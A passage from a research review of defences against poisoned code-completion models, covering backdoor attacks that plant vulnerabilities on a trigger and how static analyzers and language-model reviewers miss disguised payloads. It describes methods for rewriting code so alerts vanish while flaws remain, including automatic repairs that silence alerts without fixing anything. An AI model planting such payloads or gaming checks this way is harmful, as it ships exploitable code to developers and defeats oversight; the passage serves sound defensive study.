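| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | AI-written | 94.1% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Real | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | AI-written | 67.2% | 25.3% | 10.4% | 19.1% |

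The researchers chose real files from public repositories where the weakness could plausibly arise. On 1,000 randomly chosen real files, the rates with the trigger ranged from 1.0% for SQL injection to 83.2% for cross-site scripting.

Even the clean model introduced path traversal in 29.3% of the AI-written files that had no set layout, more than twice the poisoned model's rate. A team comparing the two models on those files would have judged the poisoned one safer.

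The attack also worked on Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, with rates of 71.7% to 95.4% on the AI-written files, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with rates of 27.5% to 82.5%. Starting the prompt with instructions to write secure code had almost no effect. The poisoned copies of the main model lost some general ability. Their pass rates on HumanEval, a standard programming test, were between 73.8% and 82.9%, down from 85.4%.

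### Why CodeShield missed three weaknesses out of four

Tran and colleagues then ran CodeShield on vulnerable completions from a smaller poisoned model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat. With the trigger present, CodeShield flagged 74.1% of the vulnerable completions for OS command injection. It flagged 0% for input validation, path traversal and cross-site scripting. The paper gives no figure for SQL injection.

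Tran and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack is stealthy, but CodeShield did no better on the vulnerable code that the model sometimes wrote without the trigger. It flagged 73.8% of the command injection cases and, again, none of the cases involving the other three weaknesses. This suggests that the backdoor was not what hid the vulnerabilities.

The researchers used CodeQL to pick out vulnerable training examples and did not disguise them to get past CodeShield, so the misses point to CodeShield's rules and the depth of its analysis. OS command injection is often visible in a single line, such as a call that passes text to the system shell, which a pattern can match. In path traversal and cross-site scripting, each line may look ordinary, and the danger comes from how data moves through the program.

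Flawed input validation can be even harder to detect. One example in the paper redirects visitors to a web address after checking only that the address contains a trusted site's name. The check looks sensible, but an attacker's address can contain that name too. CodeQL includes a query for this mistake, but an analyzer without one can't distinguish this code from a properly validated redirect.

The experiment does not show why CodeShield missed the vulnerable code. CodeShield may have had no rule for these forms of the weakness, or a rule that could not follow the data through the code. Its quick first check may also have let the code through.

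CodeQL caught every vulnerable completion because its results determined which completions counted as vulnerable, so the comparison doesn't show that CodeQL is better at detecting them. Any vulnerable completions it missed were counted as secure, so the true attack success rates could be higher than the published ones. Any false alarms would have inflated the published rates. CodeQL was also used to select the training examples, which probably led the poisoned models to write vulnerabilities in forms that CodeQL recognizes.

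### What CodeQL misses

Measuring CodeQL's recall requires judging the code by another method. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 40 AI-written outputs, balanced between ones that CodeQL had flagged and ones it had passed. The inspectors disagreed with CodeQL on three outputs, one false alarm and two missed vulnerabilities. The result is reassuring about CodeQL's judgments, but the sample is small and the queries had already been manually inspected on that benchmark.

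Static analyzers did worse in a much larger test. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task was meant to provoke. The reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the samples. CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision, while Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision. These figures imply that CodeQL flagged roughly a tenth of the secure samples and Semgrep roughly a third.

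Semgrep missed almost half of the vulnerable samples and raised a similar number of false alarms. Overall totals would have concealed these errors because the two kinds cancelled out. Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure, and the reviewers passed 61%.

GPT-4o had criticized and revised its own code before the reviewers saw it, which may have removed the easier mistakes. One remaining sample resembles the redirect payload above. It used a more elaborate check that an attacker could still bypass, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged it. A query written for one form of a mistake may miss another, even when nobody is trying to hide the mistake.

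*Broken by Default* (2026) shows that static analyzers can miss almost all flaws that their rules don't describe. It used a formal solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code contained flaws, then ran CodeQL on them. CodeQL flagged none. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged two, both because a Semgrep rule matched a different risky call in the same code. CodeQL's queries for integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) look for tainted data or known unsafe patterns, while the solver checks the arithmetic itself.

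### Recall on real vulnerabilities

Researchers who build static analyzers seldom measure how many vulnerabilities their tools miss. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 39 papers that reported recall and nine that reported a false positive rate. Most of the papers showed only that the tool could find some vulnerabilities.

In *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing SAST Tools for Python* (2026), Gu and colleagues ran nine static analyzers on two sets of Python programs. The first set contains 120 programs written by DeepSeek-V3, each with a single known vulnerability, and a corrected version of each. The second contains 108 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects, 98 of them with a corrected version. Both sets cover command injection, code injection, unsafe loading of stored objects,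 cross-site scripting, path traversal and SQL injection.

| Tool | Recall, AI-written programs | Corrected versions flagged | Recall, real projects | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 40.0% | 17% | 27.8% | 20% |
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 13% | 40.7% | 23% |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 8% | 31.8% | 13% |
| PyFlow | 85.8% | 17% | 48.1% | 21% |

The shares of corrected versions that were flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall. PyFlow is the researchers' own taint analyzer, and the other tools ran with their default settings.

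The AI-written programs are probably the closest published match to a plain payload in generated code. Each is short and self-contained, with one deliberate, undisguised vulnerability. CodeQL and Bandit still missed about 60% of these vulnerabilities. Semgrep did better than CodeQL despite its simpler analysis, so following data across functions does not guarantee higher recall.

Recall fell for eight of the nine tools on the real projects. Snyk, a commercial analyzer, fell the most, from 70.5% to 11.9%. Gu and colleagues' own tool did not finish within ten minutes on 45 of the 206 real program versions, and they counted each timeout as no detection. Running time therefore limits how deeply a tool can analyze code, even when no developer is waiting for the result.

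CodeQL's recall was similar in other recent tests, at 20.0% on 130 known vulnerabilities in *QLCoder* (2025) and 28.4% in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025). Its precision varied much more, from an average of 5.5% in *QLCoder* to 72.3% on the real projects in Gu and colleagues' test. This is partly because the vulnerabilities CodeQL missed lower the average in *QLCoder*.

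For C and C++, an alert can be useless for telling vulnerable code from fixed code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested Semgrep on nearly 20,000 vulnerable and fixed cases. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. A fix often changes very little code, so a rule that matches the surrounding pattern will flag both versions.

Lunghi and colleagues found the same problem in web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which they tested with live attacks. Attackers could exploit 38.6% of the working applications that Semgrep or Bandit flagged, and 41.0% of all working applications. The most frequent alert was for servers that accept connections on every network interface, which is often unsafe. Here the specification required it, because the applications ran in containers and the tests could not otherwise reach them.

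### Code with gaps

All these measurements used whole programs or finished functions. A filter that runs during generation often has to scan code with parts still missing.

*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of missing code on static analyzers. A diffusion language model fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so an analyzer run between passes has to scan an incomplete program. The researchers used the analyzer's alerts to choose which parts the model would rewrite. Without an analyzer, 54.7% of the completed programs were secure, compared with 62.7% with either Bandit or Semgrep. CodeQL timed out and made no difference.

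The researchers then built an analyzer that accepts incomplete programs, using only existing detection rules from CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. The share of secure programs rose to 80.7%, and generation took 6.1% longer, compared with 36% for Bandit and 288% for Semgrep. Better handling of gaps may not account for the whole difference, because the new analyzer also combined three sets of rules and could more precisely locate the code that needed rewriting. Even so, the result suggests that some misses on unfinished code come from how a tool processes the code, and that better rules alone would not remove them.

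### Writing a rule for a suspected payload

A defender can replace a tool's standard rules with custom ones. Marquer and colleagues built an analyzer for which a security expert defines each type of vulnerability and, where necessary, marks the sources and sinks in the program. It found all 108 real vulnerabilities, of 37 types, in a test on Python packages, with one false alarm. The best of four other tools, including Bandit and Semgrep, found 59.66%. The comparison favours the new analyzer, since the same team wrote the definitions and assembled the test, but it shows that static analysis can detect many weaknesses that the standard rules miss.

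*QLCoder* automates a similar idea by having a language model write a CodeQL query for each known vulnerability. About half of the queries detected their target vulnerability and raised no false alarm on the corrected code. CodeQL's standard queries found only a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the same study.

Custom rules can also reduce false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms in Java projects and found recurring causes. Adjusting the queries to recognize those causes eliminated 81.8% of the false alarms. The 500 came from the ten queries with the worst records, so the improvement would probably be smaller for other queries.

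This approach suits a team that suspects a particular payload, for instance after a report that a model it uses suggests direct calls to Jinja2. The team can write a rule for that call, test it on its own code and run it on every completion. A team with no such lead has to rely on general rules.

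## Why do disguised vulnerabilities get past static analyzers?

A static analysis rule, even one written for a specific suspected payload, describes how insecure code is written. The attacker only needs the code's effect, and can usually write code that produces it in many ways. A disguised payload still creates the vulnerability but no longer matches the rule. Rule writers can add each new form as they discover it, but they cannot list every form in advance.

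### What no analyzer can decide

Part of the reason is mathematical. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others do not, no procedure can correctly sort every program into the two groups. This result, known as Rice's theorem, means that no static analyzer can correctly determine for every program whether it can put unescaped input on a web page.

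No analyzer can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever puts unescaped input on a web page. If one could, we could take any program that never displays a web page, add a final line that puts unescaped input on one, and run the analyzer on the result. The combined program is vulnerable only if the original part finishes, because otherwise the last line never runs. The analyzer's answer would therefore reveal whether the original program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program.

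Despite the theorem, an analyzer can be right about most of the code people write. The theorem also does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains the word `jinja2`, and it allows tools that make only one kind of mistake. For example, an analyzer could catch every vulnerability by flagging every program it cannot prove safe, but it would raise many false alarms.

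Most designers accept some missed vulnerabilities instead. In 2015, Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately ignored some possible behaviour. Their best-known example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. Assuming that `eval` could do anything would make an analyzer's results too imprecise to use, so a practical analyzer may treat the call as doing nothing unless it can work out what the text is. This matters because few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` altogether.

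Python creates similar difficulties because a program can decide at run time which library to import, which function to call and what value a setting has. Analyzers can handle this because most programs use these features predictably. Smaragdakis, Balatsouras and colleagues say of a comparable Java feature that full coverage can be approximated for the patterns found in "regular, non-adversarial programs". Code from a poisoned model may not fit that description, because an attacker chose part of it.

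### What each kind of rule takes for granted

The three kinds of rule described earlier depend on different assumptions.

| Kind of rule | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The dangerous operation appears in a form that the rule covers | Nothing matches |
| Constant checking | The value is in the code, or the analyzer can calculate it | The analyzer does not find the unsafe value |
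| Taint analysis | The analyzer can follow the data through every step from source to sink | The trail ends before the sink |

In all three cases the usual result is no alert, which is also the result for secure code.

Taint analysis often loses track of data at a call to a library function. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain that CodeQL follows data well through code it can read but relies on hand-written models of library functions. A model specifies which of a function's outputs carry data from which inputs. If the model is missing or incomplete, CodeQL can miss the flow, even though the data still reaches the sink when the program runs.

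Cao and colleagues measured how often rewriting code can hide a vulnerability from CodeQL. They started with 172 data paths that CodeQL had correctly flagged in vulnerable JavaScript packages. For each path, a language model rewrote one function three times, with instructions to keep the vulnerability and make the change look like routine maintenance. The model received CodeQL's alert but no information about its rules. For 26.2% of the paths, at least one rewrite removed the alert but kept the vulnerability. When the researchers asked the same model to tidy up the same functions without showing it the alert, none of its 516 rewrites did this.

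Ordinary differences in style therefore seem to be a small problem for CodeQL compared with changes aimed at a particular alert. Coding agents make such targeted changes when they revise their code in response to alerts. According to Cao and colleagues, GitHub counts a repair by Copilot Autofix, its automatic repair tool, as successful if the alert disappears, no new alert appears and the project's tests still pass. A repair can meet all three conditions without removing the vulnerability.

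Most of the gaps were small. Of the 70 rewrites that removed an alert, 64 exploited incomplete coverage of library functions that CodeQL already modelled. CodeQL's developers could close some of these gaps with local fixes, although all 70 rewrites still worked on a later release. Most of the test cases involved path traversal or command injection, so the 26.2% figure may not apply to other weaknesses or to Python.

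### Payloads disguised against five analyzers

For CodeBreaker, a 2024 attack on code-completion models, Yan and colleagues produced 50 disguised payloads for each of 15 Python vulnerabilities, keeping only those that passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code. They then tested the payloads on two analyzers they hadn't used for selection. Depending on the vulnerability, 94% to 100% passed SonarCloud and 62% to 100% passed CodeQL.

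The 100% pass rate on the first three analyzers is a result of the selection and does not measure how good those tools are. CodeQL was the most resistant of the five, but it caught only about 6% of the payloads on average, and none for eight of the vulnerabilities.

Disguised code that gets past some analyzers seems more likely to get past others, so the two held-out analyzers were not a fully independent test. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues also included disguised payloads that one of the first three tools had caught. CodeQL caught 38% of the Jinja2 payloads in that mixed group, compared with 8% of those that had passed all three.

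Cao and colleagues found a similar overlap. ODGen, a separately built taint analyzer, missed the vulnerability in 74% of the rewrites that hid it from CodeQL and could be tested on ODGen. Adding njsscan, a pattern matcher, still left 16 of 30 undetected by all three. A second analyzer may therefore add much less protection against disguised code than its recall on plain code suggests.

The model learned the payload even when it was disguised. After one round of training, a model poisoned with a disguised Jinja2 payload wrote it in 178 of 400 completions with the trigger phrase, compared with 154 for the plain payload. After three rounds, the counts were 123 for the disguised payload and 154 for the plain one.

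An attacker can also use several disguises at once. Yan and colleagues poisoned one model with three versions of the Jinja2 payload, and the model produced them in 59, 43 and 17 of 400 completions. A custom rule for one version would miss the other two.

### Simplifying the code before scanning it

A payload has to perform the dangerous operation when the program runs, no matter how the payload is written. One defence is to normalize the code, which means converting it to a standard form, and then apply the usual rules.

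Resolving constants is the simplest step. If a program sets a time limit of 60 × 60 seconds, the tool calculates 3,600 and substitutes that number wherever the program uses the limit. Each substitution may let the tool calculate another value, so it repeats this until nothing changes. Other steps replace an indirect function call with an equivalent direct one, or give variables standard names. CodeScan, the 2026 model-auditing tool by Yan and colleagues, normalizes syntax trees in this way to match differently written versions of the same code.

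Google uses a system of this kind, described in *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025), to analyse JavaScript malware. The language model Gemini first finds the functions that decode hidden text. Conventional software then runs those functions in isolation and puts the results back into the program. Gemini does not rewrite any code itself, because a small mistake could change what the program does. The system restores an average of 945 pieces of text per file in about two seconds. That would be too slow for a check before a code suggestion appears, but acceptable at a pull request.

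*From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) combines static analysis with controlled execution and reports an 88.2% reduction in code complexity on a JavaScript benchmark, but that figure doesn't show how many more vulnerabilities a scanner would find. Both systems were built for obfuscated code, which a tool has scrambled to make it hard to read. Google's system relies on recognizable decoding functions that one popular obfuscation tool inserts, and a short payload disguised by other means may contain nothing similar.

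*Testability Tarpits* (Al Kassar, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about scanning. It catalogues more than 270 code patterns in PHP and JavaScript that caused at least one analyzer to miss an obvious vulnerability. The best commercial tools handled only about half of the PHP patterns and 60% of the JavaScript ones. The researchers then replaced the patterns in real applications with forms that analyzers could follow, and rescanned the code.

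| | Rewritten by hand | Rewritten automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Applications changed | 10 | 1,170 |
| New alerts | 503 | 9,420 |
| New alerts checked | 503 | About 2,700 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 224 | 370 |
| False alarms | 279 | About 2,300 |

Each of the ten applications rewritten by hand had a known vulnerability that a commercial analyzer had missed. After the rewriting, the analyzers found all ten known vulnerabilities and the new ones in the table. The automatic version used only five kinds of rewrite, all for PHP.

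More than half of the new alerts were false after rewriting by hand, and about 85% of those checked were false after automatic rewriting. Al Kassar and colleagues argue that the automatic rewrites did not cause the false alarms, because they left the programs' behaviour unchanged. The rewrites let the analyzer reach code it previously couldn't follow, and it made its usual errors there. The proportion of false alarms varied widely between projects. One project's new alerts included ten real vulnerabilities and ten false alarms, while another's included one real vulnerability and 207 false alarms.

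A completion of a few lines would give the scanner much less new code than a whole application, so each scan should produce fewer alerts, though a high share of them could still be false. The applications in the study were also ordinary software that happened to be hard to analyse, so the study does not measure how well normalization works against an attacker who expects it.

No normalization procedure can reduce every pair of equivalent programs to the same text. In practice, though, normalization can make a set of rules cover many more forms of a payload than the people who wrote them listed. Cao and colleagues recommend normalization or more complete library models over simply adding more analyzers, because their three tools missed many of the same rewrites.

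### Treating an unknown value as a finding

Some values remain unknown after simplification because they come from a user, a configuration file or another service. The analyzer can raise an alert if the code's security depends on such a value.

The usual rule for the certificate check in the earlier Flask function looks for an unsafe value. A stricter rule would raise an alert unless the analyzer could confirm that the check was on. This would flag a disguised value, but it would also flag a legitimate program that reads the setting from a configuration file so that developers can use a test server.

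The number of false alarms depends on how widely the defender applies this principle. Flagging every use of a hard-to-analyse feature would be impractical, as an experiment by Yan and colleagues illustrates. They gave GPT-4 two sets of 20 harmless snippets, one that ran text as code and one that decoded text from another format. It flagged all 20 in the first set and 13 in the second. GPT-4 is an old language model, so these figures do not measure how a static rule would perform, but they show how many false alarms a reviewer can raise by objecting to a feature regardless of how the code uses it.

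When Yan and colleagues ran the five analyzers' full rule sets on disguised versions of 30 vulnerabilities, the disguises triggered no new alerts. These standard static rules did not flag code merely for being written in an unusual way.

A narrower rule would apply only to settings and calls that affect security, such as the encryption mode or the text of a database command. A short completion contains few of these, and most programs write such values directly, so false alarms should be much rarer than in the GPT-4 test. The GPT-4 figures cannot show how much rarer, but a team could find out by running the rule on its existing code before using it to block suggestions.

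### Accepting only known-safe forms

A defender can reverse the usual approach with an allow-list, which contains the safe ways to perform a sensitive operation. The scanner rejects everything else. For the Flask example, the list might accept only pages built with `render_template()`. For database queries, it might require fixed command text with user input passed separately.

This check can be exact despite Rice's theorem, because the scanner only has to decide whether the code has an approved form, not what other code would do. A new disguise doesn't help the attacker if the scanner rejects all unfamiliar code.

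However, the list has to cover the whole completion. If the scanner only checks that `render_template()` is present, a model could include that call and create a vulnerability on another line. A strict version would also reject any completion in which the scanner could not identify every imported library and every function called. This would restrict the developer to a simpler subset of Python in security-sensitive code.

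A rule that allows only an approved call can also reject legitimate code. For Flask, the training data used by Yan and colleagues gives some evidence of how many files such a rule would reject. Among about 432,000 Python files, they found 536 that used `render_template()` and only 10 that called Jinja2 directly. Allowing only `render_template()` would reject those 10 files, slightly under 2% of the two groups combined. The rate would be higher if other files built pages in ways that the search did not count. Some of the direct calls may be harmless.

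Path traversal would be harder to handle with an allow-list. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the insecure file-handling code is much more common than the direct Jinja2 call. Developers open files for many reasons, and whether a path is safe often depends on checks elsewhere in the program. An allow-list works best when most code already uses one safe form. It also helps little with flawed logic, such as the redirect check described earlier, unless the team replaces that logic with an approved function.

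### Is disguise itself a warning sign?

A completion that fills in a web page rarely has a good reason to hide which library it uses, so hiding it may deserve attention even if no vulnerability rule matches. Yan and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether code is obfuscated. They consider the idea promising but leave it for future research, and they note that developers also obfuscate code for legitimate reasons, such as protecting copyright.

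Pagano, Pisu and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscating Code Vulnerabilities against Static Analysis in JavaScript Code*, cite a survey that detected some form of obfuscation on 90% of the 10,000 most popular websites. That figure is a poor guide to what a completion model should write, because website owners often compress or scramble their code with a tool before publication, whereas a completion model works on the readable source that developers edit. Pagano and colleagues recommend undoing the obfuscation before scanning third-party code, which is more useful than treating all obfuscated code as malicious.

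Readable source code can also be hard to analyse when nobody is trying to hide anything. A program that supports plug-ins may load them by name at run time, and test files often contain encoded data. Al Kassar and colleagues examined 3,341 PHP projects and found that the average project contained 21 different patterns that caused trouble for analyzers. A completion model may reproduce such patterns simply because the surrounding project uses them.

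The warning also fails if the disguise looks ordinary. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the rewrites that removed CodeQL's alerts changed a median of three lines, compared with 14 for the harmless tidying. These small edits did not produce the scrambled code that an obfuscation detector would look for. However, the researchers themselves judged whether each change looked natural, and they already knew its effect on the alert, so independent reviewers might have been more suspicious.

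Stronger detection can force an attacker to use a more conspicuous disguise. Yan and colleagues scored how similar each disguised payload's syntax tree was to the original's, with 1 meaning no change. Payloads that had to get past only static analyzers averaged between 0.60 and 0.92, depending on the vulnerability. Those that also had to get past GPT-4 scored between 0.24 and 0.75. A check for unusual code is therefore likely to be more useful alongside other detectors than alone, since an attacker who avoids one may become easier to catch with another.

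When a suggestion is suspiciously complex, a tool can withhold it and ask a different model for a plainer version, without determining whether the first model was poisoned. If the original was harmless, the developer usually loses only a little time. If the task requires dynamic code, as in a plug-in loader, the plainer version may not work, and a person will have to review the original.

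## How well do language models detect planted vulnerabilities when they review code?

LLM review means asking a large language model to judge whether code is vulnerable. Static rules miss disguised payloads that don't match the patterns they list, but a model can often work out that an oddly assembled value is the name of a library, or the word `False`, and then judge what the code does with it. Recent models are very good at seeing through disguises but worse at deciding whether the deciphered code is a vulnerability, so they miss some payloads and flag a lot of sound code.

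### From a question to a decision

A review usually has four steps:

1. A tool collects the code. It may send the completion alone, the function or file around it, or a diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) with access to the whole repository.
2. The tool adds an instruction. An open-ended question asks for any vulnerabilities. A named question asks about one weakness, such as cross-site scripting.
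3. The reviewer answers in free text, or fills in a form with the location, type and severity of each problem.
4. The tool turns the answer into a decision to show the code, block it or alert a person.

The two kinds of question can give different results for the Flask function shown earlier, which has two flaws. An open-ended review might report the disabled certificate check but not the unescaped name, so a developer who fixed only the reported problem would still ship the other one. Asking about cross-site scripting points the reviewer to the unescaped name but not to the certificate check.

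Even if a model reviews the code correctly, the scanning tool can fail to get a clear verdict from its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, told models to begin each answer with a fixed verdict line, asked about each function three times and took the majority. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict 19.3% of the time when they capped answers at 1,024 tokens, but only 0.6% of the time with a cap of 4,096. The tool should not treat a missing verdict as "nothing found", just as it should not for code that an analyzer cannot parse. It also needs a rule for vague answers, since Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, report that models often hedge with "potentially vulnerable" instead of choosing.

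Large models usually review code too slowly to check a suggestion before the editor shows it. Timings from Dahiya and colleagues imply about 20 seconds per function for OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and over a minute for Claude. Price is less of an obstacle. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as the reviewer in their model-auditing tool, CodeScan, and each question about a short piece of code cost about a hundredth of a cent.

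### Three hundred disguised payloads

To choose that reviewer, Yan and colleagues built the most direct test so far of how well LLMs detect planted vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4 write 20 disguised samples of each of the 15 Python vulnerabilities from CodeBreaker, the 2024 attack. Ten samples of each vulnerability were meant to get past static analyzers, and the other ten were disguised further to get past GPT-4 as well.

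Yan and colleagues asked each reviewer two kinds of question. In the open-ended kind, the reviewer could report up to three vulnerabilities. For the other kind, they named the weakness the sample contained and asked whether it was present.

| Reviewer | Disguised against analyzers: open-ended | Disguised against analyzers: named | Disguised against GPT-4: open-ended | Disguised against GPT-4: named |
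|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

In the CodeBreaker paper, Yan and colleagues report that even the older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, could detect all the plain payloads from the three earlier attacks. GPT-4's low scores in the table are partly due to the samples, half of which were designed to fool it. That doesn't explain the newer models' scores on the same samples, and the extra layer of disguise made no difference to GPT-5 mini's overall recall on open-ended questions.

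Most of the remaining misses involved a few weaknesses. When asked the open-ended question, GPT-5 mini missed eight of the 150 samples disguised to evade analyzers, and six of those were versions of the direct Jinja2 call. GPT-5.4 missed 13, and seven of those were servers that accept connections on every network interface. When the question named the weakness, each model recognized all ten samples of the one it had missed most often.

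This suggests that the models could interpret the disguised code but didn't always classify its behaviour as a reportable problem. Accepting connections on every interface is sometimes a legitimate requirement, as it was in the web applications that Lunghi and colleagues tested. For a defender, the concentration of misses in one weakness matters more than the average recall, because an attacker may choose that weakness. GPT-5.4 reported it in only three of ten samples, despite an overall recall of 91%.

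Every sample in the benchmark was vulnerable, so it measures only recall. A reviewer that answered "yes" to every named question would score 100%. The near-perfect scores for named questions are therefore hard to interpret without results from the same questions on harmless code. The open-ended scores are harder to inflate if an answer had to identify the right weakness to count.

A defender also seldom knows which weakness to ask about. A team could ask about each weakness on a list, but false alarms would accumulate. Suppose each question wrongly gets a "yes" for 2% of harmless completions. If the errors are independent, asking about all 15 weaknesses would flag about 26% of harmless completions (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The share would be lower if the errors tended to fall on the same completions. Asking about a specific weakness makes most sense when a team already suspects a particular payload,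 but it could then also write a custom static rule.

### A payload disguised by a newer model

GPT-4 made the 300 samples, and attackers can now use better models. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 disguise a single Flask payload to evade detection by GPT-5 itself, then asked three models to report only confirmed vulnerabilities in the code. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini each reported a problem other than the planted vulnerability. GPT-5.6 sol, a later OpenAI model, reported no vulnerability. Its reasoning showed that it had correctly worked out what the code did but had not classed this as a confirmed vulnerability.

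One sample is too few to estimate a detection rate, and the demand for confirmed problems may have made the reviewer too cautious. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will catch whatever a weaker one wrote. It also shows how much detection results depend on scoring. GPT-5 had flagged the plain version of this payload as template injection, an attack in which a visitor's input becomes part of the page template and can run code on the server. That explanation is doubtful, because the template came from a file and the visitor supplied only a value to insert in it. Cross-site scripting is the more likely danger. GPT-5 mini gave nearly the same explanation for the disguised version, and Yan and colleagues counted it as wrong. A tool that blocked code after any finding would have stopped the payload both times.

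### A steady average can hide lost detections

A broader study of older models, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a less favourable picture. It applied 19 kinds of obfuscation to vulnerable code in four programming languages and tested 15 models, the newest from the generation of OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Overall, the models detected about as many vulnerabilities after obfuscation as before. In Python, 7.5% of cases changed from detected to missed and 6.7% from missed to detected. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps detection by removing misleading surface details.

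Although the total number of detections held steady, many of the original detections were lost. On average, the 15 models detected only about 17% of the original Python vulnerabilities, so losing 7.5% of all cases means losing more than two-fifths of those detections. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. But the new detections don't stop an attacker who tries several disguises and keeps one that works.

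Detection rates were low partly because Li and colleagues required models to identify both the type and location of the vulnerability correctly. When they accepted any answer that flagged the code, the detection rate rose by roughly 40% on average, and obfuscation rarely reduced it. That result would be more convincing with tests on harmless code, because a model that flags anything unusual would also score well.

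The most drastic transformations hid far more vulnerabilities than average, particularly in C and C++. But they also produce code that looks nothing like an ordinary completion, so a developer would have more reason to question it. Models with fewer than eight billion parameters were the least stable, which is a drawback for a team that wants a small, fast reviewer. Two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, detected more vulnerabilities than the models alone, but they also missed some that they had caught before obfuscation.

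### How often reviewers flag sound code

GPT-4 flagged most of the harmless snippets in the 2024 tests described earlier, and newer models still raise many false alarms. Dahiya and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them vulnerable. False positive rates ranged from 15% to 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall, at 92.3%, but also flagged 43.1% of the harmless functions.

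Dahiya and colleagues work for a company that makes a specialized security model, which ranked first in their comparison with a false positive rate of 9.7%. They have a commercial reason to emphasize the weaknesses of general models, but the functions came from another group's public test set, which limits how much they could bias the result.

Even the lowest false positive rate among the general models would be a problem for routine scanning. In the earlier example of 100,000 completions, a reviewer with a 15% rate would raise about 15,000 false alarms, more than ten times as many as the static detector behind CodeShield.

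Cichoń and Dmitruk set a harder test. They collected pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and the developers' fixed version, and showed the models one function at a time. The model had to flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one. The table below shows the results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs. Its first two columns are calculated from the published outcomes.

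| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest recall here, but it flagged nearly everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with an imaginary reviewer that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability *p*. That reviewer's recall and false positive rate would both be *p*, so the gap between a model's recall and its false positive rate (the first two columns) shows how much its answer depends on whether the flaw is there. The gap is 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3 and 9 for GPT-5.2. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models in the study.

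The models usually gave both versions the same answer, which suggests they were reacting to the code the versions shared. A function that copies data into a buffer may look dangerous with or without the check that makes it safe. The code did contain usable information about the difference, since a simple classifier that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained on the internal activity of six open models ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' own verdicts did so in 50% to 57%. On pairs of matched length, the classifier reached 78%, compared with 64% for a method based only on token frequency.

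Most harmless completions are not near-copies of vulnerable code, so everyday false positive rates should be lower than those in the table. Some fixed functions may also contain other flaws, or look unsafe without the code that calls them. Yet a planted payload can differ from the safe version by a single call, as in the Flask example, so a reviewer has to tell near-copies apart to block the payload without also blocking the safe version.

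In the CodeScan experiments, GPT-5 mini also sometimes mistook invalid or incomplete code for vulnerable code. In one case, it read a garbled expression as a valid network setting. Yan and colleagues told it to ignore one common way of accepting connections on every interface, because unpoisoned models often wrote it. A team that deploys a reviewer will probably need similar exceptions, and an attacker could use any of them to get a payload past the reviewer.

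### Reviewers that can search the repository

Many false alarms and misses come from judging a function without the code around it. An agentic reviewer can open other files, search for callers and trace data through the program. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agentic reviewers on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into major software projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the change, its description and the full repository, with no hint about the flaw.

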